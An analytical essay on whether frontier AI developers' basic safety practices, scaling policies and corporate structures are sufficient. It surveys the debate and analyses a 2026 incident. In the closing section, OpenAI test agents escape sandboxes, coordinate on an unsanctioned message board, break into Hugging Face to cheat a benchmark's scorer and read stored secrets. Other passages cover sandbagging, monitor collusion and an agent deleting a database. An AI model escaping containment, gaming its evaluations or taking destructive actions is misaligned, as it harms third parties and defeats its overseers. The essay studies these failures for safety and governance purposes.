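# Are basic safety practices enough for frontier AI developers? The effect of voluntary commitments and company structure

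## Frontier developers, their safety practices and their legal forms

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Few laws bind them yet, so they choose most of their safety precautions themselves. They follow ordinary safety practices that any careful technology firm could adopt, and many publish policies that set stronger precautions for models with more dangerous abilities. Some have also set up a board or trust whose job is to put a mission ahead of profit. Researchers, governments and the companies themselves have argued since 2023 over whether these measures are enough.

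The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. Five of the companies are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are Chinese, and Mistral is French. The institute started from a public leaderboard of models in April 2026, but it also wanted North America, Europe and Asia represented, and it kept DeepSeek although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time. The list is therefore a little wider than a strict reading of "frontier". Only the five American companies had published full safety frameworks, and the arguments over policies and company structure are mostly about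 them.

The oldest worry is misuse. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives the standard example in its essay *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Someone with enough biology expertise could probably build a dangerous weapon today, and a model that guides people through the laboratory protocols would give many more people that ability. In computer security, this kind of risk is no longer hypothetical. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some runs for under $50.

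Theft of a model makes misuse much harder to stop. Anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can run the model where the developer can't monitor it and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

A model can also do damage that nobody asked for. Developers now deploy models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

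The breach was serious but far smaller than the harms the companies' policies address. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as devastation on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it.

### The basic safety practices

Testing before release is meant to reveal dangerous abilities and weak protections. Evaluators send the model harmful requests and record what it does. In red-teaming, specialists try to get past the protections with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. These tests can miss a lot. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper that argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, because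 it may respond properly at first and then give way as the user gradually changes the context.

Training models to refuse should keep users from getting dangerous help just by asking for it. Developers train a model on human raters' scores of its answers, and they also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that sophisticated attackers still got through about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure comes from developers' own reports on models released up to July 2025, so it describes the generation before today's models.

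Access limits keep a model's dangerous abilities and its weights away from people who might abuse them. A company can offer the model's strongest cyber abilities only to vetted customers, or restrict which employees and machines can access the weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, chiefly to make theft harder.

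Isolated test environments, or sandboxes, cut a model off from the internet and from real systems so that its actions during training or testing don't affect anything outside. Monitoring is meant to catch harmful actions by users or the model that the earlier measures didn't prevent. Developers can monitor requests, outputs, the model's internal computations and the hardware it runs on. Incident response limits the damage after something goes wrong. Staff shut off the affected system, find the cause, fix it and tell the people harmed.

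OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, assigns sandboxing to the research stage, alignment tests (of whether a model does what its developers intend) and close monitoring to internal use, and protection against misuse to public release. The reasoning behind such layers is that each one misses some attacks, but an attack has to get through all of them. If three layers each stopped nine attacks in ten, and failed independently, one attack in a thousand would succeed. That independence is doubtful, since a trick that fools the model may well fool a monitor built on a similar model.

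All six practices predate the current models, and most were designed around a model's release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge "during AI development itself". Testing a model just before release is too late to prevent harm it causes during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, though OpenAI calls that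 standard aspirational for now.

### From the White House to company policies

Companies began turning these practices into joint public promises in 2023. On 21 July President Biden brought together Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights against outsiders and insiders, and make it easy for third parties to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems can and can't do, research societal risks such as bias, and develop AI for problems like cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined on 12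 September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

None of the eight commitments specifies a consequence for a bad test result. A company that ran the tests, found a dangerous ability and released the model anyway would arguably have kept its testing commitment.

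A responsible scaling policy is an attempt to close that gap. ("Scaling" here means making models more capable.) In METR's definition, such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling until those protections improve. A good policy, on this account, has five parts:

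- limits, meaning the test results that would show it's unsafe to go on;
- the protections needed to contain the risk;
- evaluation procedures that catch warning signs early;
- a planned response, including a pause if protections can't catch up;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check and criticise.

For example, if a model could give real help with bioweapons, the developer would have to make sure that no user can extract that help and that no malicious actor can steal the weights. If it couldn't rule out misuse by users, it would withhold the model, even from its own staff. If the weights might be stolen, it would secure them as well as it could and build no further models with that ability until its security was good enough. METR expected voluntary commitments like these to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" and offered the policies as a first step that companies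 could take before regulation.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its essay. Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy, and credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. Level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic left level 4 undefined.

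Anthropic said the level 2 measures overlapped heavily with the White House commitments, so the new content was at level 3. At that level, the company promised not to deploy a model if testing by world-class red-teamers showed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, which it contrasted with only promising to do red-teaming. The scheme also implied that Anthropic would temporarily stop training if its models advanced faster than its ability to apply the required measures.

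Governments then took up the idea. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain what the company would do if it reached one. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with outside input "as appropriate", and the text contains no penalty for breaking the promise. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed in February 2025.

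Twelve companies had policies of this kind in print by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The policies differ in name (OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework) and in content. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found measures to prevent misuse of deployed models in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. These counts show only whether a provision exists, so a firm promise to stop counts the same as a heavily qualified one.

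Several Seoul signatories, including Mistral, had published nothing by then, and the companies that did publish have kept revising their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. California's Senate Bill 53 now makes part of the system mandatory. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, though each company still writes its own.

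### Four legal forms

A company can rewrite its policy whenever the people in charge agree to. Anthropic's first policy required the board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can now appoint a majority of the company's directors. The protection such a rule gives depends on who chooses the directors and whose interests they are legally required to serve, so the company's legal form matters.

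A nonprofit has no owners. It can earn money and pay salaries, but it can't distribute profits, and its assets must serve the purpose in its charter. In the United States, a state attorney general can go to court to enforce that purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015.

A capped-profit subsidiary is a for-profit company that is controlled by a nonprofit and limits what investors can earn. OpenAI devised this arrangement, which is not a standard category of company law, in 2019 to raise money that donors would not supply. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

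A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public benefit written into its charter and no cap on returns. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit, but lets them decide how much weight to give each. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, so members of the public cannot sue under this provision even if they think the company has neglected its mission. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025, though the nonprofit still controls it.

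Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are ordinary corporations, whose directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Courts give directors wide latitude, so a board that delays a product for safety can usually defend the decision as good for the business in the long run. But corporate law doesn't require the board to weigh the public's interest separately.

### Why safety outcomes are hard to measure

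Comparing the harm each company's models have done cannot show how well these practices and structures prevent the gravest harms, because no model is known to have caused a catastrophe on the scale of Anthropic's definition. A few years without one is weak evidence of safety. If such events arrived at random at an average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none in three years would still be about 5 percent ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$). Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a hundred years would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, with models that stayed the same throughout. Direct evidence on the safeguards is also thin. Bengio and colleagues attribute this partly to the pace of development, which makes it hard to test protections under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them.

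The Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade the nine companies' practices on 37 indicators. Overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute relied mainly on public documents and on a survey that five of the companies answered, and it acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims or see what they spend on protecting their model weights. A company that does good safety work but discloses little of it will therefore score badly. A company can also score well and still have a serious failure. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, and its agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. One breach doesn't prove the grade wrong, but a company can evidently test thoroughly and still fail to control its agents.

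Incident counts are closer to a measure of outcomes, but they depend on who is looking. ITPro reported that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as signs of a "loss of control". That number is an allegation in a lawsuit, and a company with poor monitoring would have fewer incidents on record. Anthropic's announcement that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems is similarly ambiguous, since the number could reflect diligence or how exposed the company had been.

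A commitment to safety is harder to fake when a company has to give something up for it. Mathur reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But outsiders can't check whether training would have started on the earlier date. Such decisions are also useful to the companies in lobbying. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, describes the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI citing their own voluntary pauses as they pressed for tighter rules on the whole industry.

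## Are ordinary safety practices enough? The main positions

Almost everyone in this debate supports testing, access limits and monitoring, but they disagree about how much protection these practices can give. Some think ordinary engineering and law are enough, because AI spreads slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. Others think the known measures would remove much of the risk if companies carried them out properly. A stricter position is that AI companies should meet the standards of nuclear power and other industries in which a failure can kill many people. The strictest is that no known measure would control a system more capable than its overseers, so companies should slow down or stop before they build one.

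### Ordinary engineering, law and gradual deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for ordinary methods in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology in this sense can still transform society, as electricity and the internet did.

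They separate three things that move at different speeds: better AI methods, products that use those methods, and people's adoption of the products. They argue that most benefits and harms come with adoption, which takes decades. In earlier work, they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old, largely because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so its accuracy in testing came partly from flagging cases that doctors were already treating.

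Slow adoption gives people time to find such mistakes. Organisations try a system on unimportant tasks before they trust it with important ones. They would never give more responsibility to a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly. Engineers already have many controls for the systems that are trusted with important tasks. Fail-safes return a system to a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers halt it when it passes a set limit. Under the security rule of "least privilege", each user or program gets only the access its task requires.

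Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on the safeguards that developers build into models. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a phisher, so training a model to refuse it will either block honest users or miss criminals. They prefer defences against the later steps of an attack, such as email filters, browser warnings and the screening of people who order biological materials. They also don't rely on companies' goodwill, since companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, raced to cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Arguably, then, they believe that ordinary practices across the whole of society are enough, but that the part developers supply isn't enough by itself.

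This approach accepts some harm. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, they think it is normal for a new technology to go through a period of safety chaos before regulation catches up. Their essay also shows that regulation can fail to catch up. Regulators were able to revoke the licence of the self-driving car company Cruise because people can usually trace a crash to the car that caused it. Social media companies faced much less pressure, partly because researchers still can't agree on how much harm their algorithms do. Frontier AI could follow either example, because investigators can trace a break-in by a company's own agents, but nobody may ever learn that a chatbot helped an attacker.

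The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes the claim about slow adoption. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals still lack a good AI sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions deciding to adopt it. Another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These figures show fast uptake, but they don't show that people have lost the chance to correct mistakes. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for problems still decides on the treatment.

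The group's point about AI companies is harder to answer. These companies are the first and most skilled users of their own models, and few regulations slow them down, so a model can have large effects before it has any customers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and that it ran without the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's products.

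In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker needn't go through slow organisational adoption to cause harm. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how much society invests in defence. This is less reassuring than the argument from slow adoption, because somebody has to make the investment.

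### Known measures, poorly carried out

Another argument is that companies already know most of what they should do but don't fully do it. The best evidence of agreement on what they should do comes from early in the debate. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices, and 51 experts replied.

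On average, 85.2 percent of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that leading AI companies should follow a given practice, and 4.6 percent disagreed. Agreement reached 98 percent, or all but one of the 51 respondents, for risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on model use, and red-teaming. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), people who worked at AI companies gave the highest average rating, 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. So it's hard to blame ignorance when companies omit these practices, although the employees who answered didn't necessarily control budgets or release dates.

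The survey didn't measure how much risk these practices would remove. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise but also for their availability and willingness to take part, so the sample may over-represent people who already favoured such measures. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing that a company "should" do something. Support was weakest for notifying other AI companies (an average rating of 0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting AI companies scrutinise one another (0.7). These practices could make a company lose its lead or reveal its secrets, which suggests that the consensus was partly limited to practices that don't help competitors.

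Schuett and colleagues recommended that companies compare the list with their own practice, find the gaps and follow through on commitments such as outside audits. They didn't claim that filling the gaps would make frontier AI safe. But if a company can remove a good part of the risk with methods it already has, it should do so however much risk remains.

This reasoning works best for measures a small team can run without disturbing others, such as reviewing logs of how staff and agents use the company's models. Even managers who cared little about catastrophic risk might tolerate such measures, since stopping them would be more trouble than allowing them. A few determined employees could then meaningfully reduce the risk at an otherwise careless company.

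Most useful safeguards disrupt work. Cutting a test system off from the internet breaks tools that researchers rely on, and requiring a second approval delays a launch. Such measures may cost little money, but they take time, and when rivals are only a few months apart, the people whose work is delayed have a strong argument for dropping them. Competition may therefore be the cause of what is called a failure of execution.

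Good execution also has limits. In 2025, sophisticated attackers got past, about half the time, protections that developers had put in place. Companies could have applied these protections more widely, but they would still have needed better ones.

### The standards of mature industries

The argument for stricter standards starts with how other dangerous industries handle what they don't know. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of five AI companies with practice in nuclear power, petroleum and spaceflight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay, but the views are the three authors' own. The essay covers documents from December 2023 to March 2025, and the companies have since rewritten some of the criticised wording.

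Critics' basic complaint is that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against those, whereas mature industries assume they have missed something. The petroleum industry, for instance, separates known risks, which someone has documented and either mitigated or formally accepted, from unknown ones. Investigators then study accidents and near misses to try to make unknown risks known. Nuclear plants have enough redundancy that operators can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. NASA frequently publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt.

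Collman and colleagues found nothing comparable at the AI companies. None of the five frameworks provided for estimating probabilities or stated how much remaining risk the company would accept. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough, whereas an engineer in a mature industry would treat poor understanding as a reason for more caution.

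The companies also tended to treat a test result as the limit of what a model could do, when it is only a lower bound. A model that fails to design a pathogen in a test may still be able to do it. Users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The frameworks allowed for false alarms but mostly ignored the chance that a test would miss a real danger.

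To correct this, Collman and colleagues want each developer to publish its estimate of the total risk it is creating, the reliability of its safeguards, the error rates of its tests and the remaining risk it will accept, and to explain how it reached each figure. Rough guesses would do at first. They point out that a 20 percent chance of disaster has very different practical implications from a 2 percent or a 0.2 percent chance.

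Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers have no foundation. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they say that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, like an insurer's record of car accidents, or an exact model, like the odds in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Project replies that estimates for nuclear war have the same problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, but nobody concludes that governments should ignore the risk.

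The two sides are partly talking about different numbers. Nobody can measure the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in the next decade, but a developer can measure how often a monitor misses a planted attack and report that figure with its uncertainty. Combining such figures into an estimate for the whole system is harder, because safeguards may fail together.

### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

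Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much shared failures matter. Suppose a developer has three safeguards against dangerous requests: a filter on what users type, a model trained to refuse, and a monitor that reads the model's answers. Suppose also, for illustration, that each fails 10 percent of the time. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together 0.1 percent of the time.

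Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three together. For example, all three might use models trained on similar data, so that the same disguised wording fools them all. This fraction is the "beta" of the model's name. The shared cause defeats everything $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ of the time. Each safeguard also fails on its own the other 9 percent of the time, and three such failures coincide with a chance of $0.09^3$. The total is

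$$0.01 + 0.09^3 \approx 0.0107,$$

or about 1.1 percent. That is nearly eleven times the figure for independent safeguards, even though each one is exactly as reliable as before.

Adding more safeguards of the same kind then achieves very little:

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
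| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

Adding more safeguards of the same kind never brings the risk below 1 percent, because the shared cause makes the new ones fail too. The developer would do better to make the safeguards less alike. Halving the shared fraction, from a tenth to a twentieth, lowers the risk for three safeguards to about 0.6 percent. If the fraction stays at a tenth, adding a fourth safeguard that also fails 10 percent of the time, but for entirely unrelated reasons, lowers the risk to about 0.1 percent. A check by the company that sells synthetic DNA might be close to unrelated, since a trick that fools a chatbot wouldn't normally fool a supplier who screens the order itself. This is a good argument for the defences outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

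The model has two serious limitations when applied to AI. Engineers can estimate the shared fraction for pumps and valves from long records of failures, but AI developers have few such records and keep changing their systems. The model also treats failures as chance events. An attacker who discovers the shared weakness can use it every time, so the safeguards will almost always fail against that attacker until someone repairs them.

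### Slowing down or stopping

Collman and colleagues believe that if anyone creates artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at the current level of understanding, "the most likely outcome is disaster". They don't expect engineers at AI companies to devise adequate safeguards against a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Their comparison with nuclear plants doesn't require these beliefs, and someone could reject them while accepting everything Collman and colleagues write about risk estimates.

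They reason that a very capable system would search for gaps in its safeguards. If the safeguards covered 99 percent of the possible routes to harm, a system that reliably found the other 1 percent would still nearly always get through. Google DeepMind's framework proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning, but the model may outwit a weaker monitor or collude with a monitor that is a copy of itself. In the beta-factor example, the model's own ability would then be a shared cause of failure, and the risk of that failure would grow as the model improved.

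On this view, stricter testing helps only if the company is prepared to act on the results. Collman and colleagues want developers to stop when the estimated risk is too high, or to explain publicly why continuing is worth the risk. They also want regulators with the skill to judge the estimates and the power to halt dangerous research. They expect an honest estimate to show that continued scaling is reckless. Company heads have also called for a slower pace, but that is a much smaller step than admitting that none of their safeguards would work.

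The AI Futures Project is also pessimistic about superintelligence but sees more use for ordinary controls. It expects them to work while AI is close to human level, and to allow time for better methods. But it argues that monitoring can't replace alignment once a system is far more capable than the people watching it. It compares this to the CIA's position. Good cybersecurity protects most people from most criminals, but the CIA also has to worry about whether its own employees are Russian spies.

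Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise. They doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI, except in a few areas such as chess. They also think attempts to restrict the technology would fail. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, and it was enforceable only because weapons need enriched uranium. In their view, AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main techniques are public and models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best. They argue in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a government trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to license releases, restrict downloadable models and keep extending its powers. Even then, a single discovery that made training cheaper could undo the effort.

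This is a strong objection to relying on restrictions against misuse, the essay's subject, but a weaker objection to a pause in building superintelligence. If the danger comes from the most capable system, halting the leading developers delays that danger at least until others catch up. A few months' delay may help a lot if people use the time to test safeguards or agree on wider limits, but very little otherwise.

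As an alternative, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. This includes helping schools, hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software, rewarding people who report such flaws, and improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help no matter which company's model an attacker used. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have so far done little of this, and they blame a federal government that is bad at ordinary policymaking. As with the companies' own safety practices, there is a gap between what people know how to do and what they have done.

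### What would have to be true

These positions differ most sharply over whether people can recover from the most serious failures. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably contributed to a sudden fall in share prices and regulators responded with new limits on trading. Collman and colleagues give cars as another example of learning from failure. Manufacturers sold cars in large numbers for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many people died, but society could learn from their deaths, which it couldn't do after an accident that killed everyone.

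Narayanan and Kapoor call that last possibility a speculative risk, because nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. They would prioritize research and resilience over drastic restrictions. The AI Futures Project compares this view to the thinking of some observers in early March 2020, who discounted forecasts of a Covid pandemic because they depended on unproven assumptions. By the time those assumptions proved right, the best time to act had passed. The comparison is a fair warning about waiting for proof, but it is weak evidence about AI. Pandemics had happened before, while an AI takeover hasn't, and it is easy to find alarms that came to nothing, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which the group itself mentions.

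Another disagreement is about whether AI systems will work against their safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor describe deception by AI as "a mere engineering problem", and note that developers have an advantage over the system because they can examine its internals. They also predicted that a system that took instructions too literally would fail early tests and never reach consequential work. Events in 2026 have counted against that prediction. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

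In both cases the agents were trying to finish tasks that people had given them, and neither case shows an AI system with a lasting aim of escaping control. But a safeguard can be an obstacle to finishing a task, and an agent that is good at getting round obstacles may get round the safeguard too. So even developers who think hostile AI is fanciful can't treat safeguard failures as purely random. However, both incidents were limited and people found out about them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to learn from incidents like these.

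The remaining disagreement is about speed. The AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years AI will improve itself in a loop that leads to systems far beyond human ability. It agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that progress will be continuous, but continuous progress can still be too fast for institutions to follow. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, similarly argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies.

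Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because products, organisations and laws would still change slowly. Better models alone therefore won't settle the dispute. Refuting them would require showing that an AI company could turn rapid internal progress into large effects on the outside world before anyone else had adopted the technology. The AI Futures Project expects this. If it is right, society's slow adoption of AI would give little protection, and the precautions inside a few companies would matter far more than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

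## What the 2026 agent incidents showed about basic safeguards

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 started inside OpenAI, in tests of the company's own models, so OpenAI's internal safeguards were the first that could have stopped it. The incident is also unusually well documented. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. It is by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which also studies the risks of advanced AI.

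### The decisions before the break-in

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes. Many had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from an internal OpenAI service that many sandboxes shared. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task used the service to leave a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. OpenAI hadn't intended these agents to communicate with one another.

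In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have, but the activity continued for another month.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI's report gives no reason for this advice. Staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking.

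The agents' heavy use crashed the service late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked a flaw in the software and reported it to the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the early hours of 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet.

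Staff had repaired the software, but they restarted tests with a model that had been trained while the message board and the forbidden internet access were available. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or its significance. The team in late May and the responders on 27 June had seen it, so the company had the information it needed, but that information hadn't reached the people deciding whether to restart.

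### The attack and its discovery

According to METR, the new round of ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

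METR found that the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to cheat on the ExploitGym test. They were trying to learn how its automated scorer worked so that they could get it to pass tasks they couldn't solve. They had read that the scorer checked how an agent reached its answer, and they were trying to get round that check, but OpenAI's version didn't include it.

OpenAI did not know about this while it was happening. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a security incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff back to the ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July they connected those runs with the break-in, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI disclosed its role the following day.

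Stopping the agents on 19 July also took hours. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began shutting down the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

In its technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day, it writes that they "should have". The stronger wording seems right, at least for the decision to restart. The 27 June alert may have been ambiguous, but an administrator-level compromise is serious by the standards of any software company. Two days was also too little time to find out how the agents had been using the service.

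### Which practices failed

Several basic practices failed, for different reasons:

| Practice | What happened | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a test works | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some were impossible | Absent |
| Passing on warnings | The leaders of the July response didn't know what a team had seen in May | Partly absent: the rules for reporting agents' misbehaviour were unclear |
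| Stopping a suspicious run | Staff let the test continue on 27 June | Present but not applied |
| Monitoring agents' reasoning | OpenAI had monitors but didn't run them on these tests | Present but not applied |
| Least privilege | Many research tasks shared one credential until July | Present but not applied |
| Isolation | Sandboxes blocked direct internet access, but agents found unknown flaws in the shared service | Applied and insufficient |
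| Repair after an incident | Staff fixed the known flaw, and agents found another | Applied and insufficient |
| Security monitoring | Tools raised alerts before and after the attack, but OpenAI didn't detect the attack itself | Applied and insufficient |

The faulty test tasks gave the agents much of their reason to cheat. OpenAI found that the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and they were more likely to try forbidden methods the longer they worked. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding an agent for reporting one, is ordinary quality control and would have removed that incentive.

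The missing monitors are the clearest failure of execution. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts and flags signs of misbehaviour. It covered many of the company's largest training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, where capable models had access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A test in an isolated sandbox would have seemed safer, provided the isolation held. If OpenAI left the monitors off for this reason, it was relying on isolation both to contain the agents and to justify not monitoring them.

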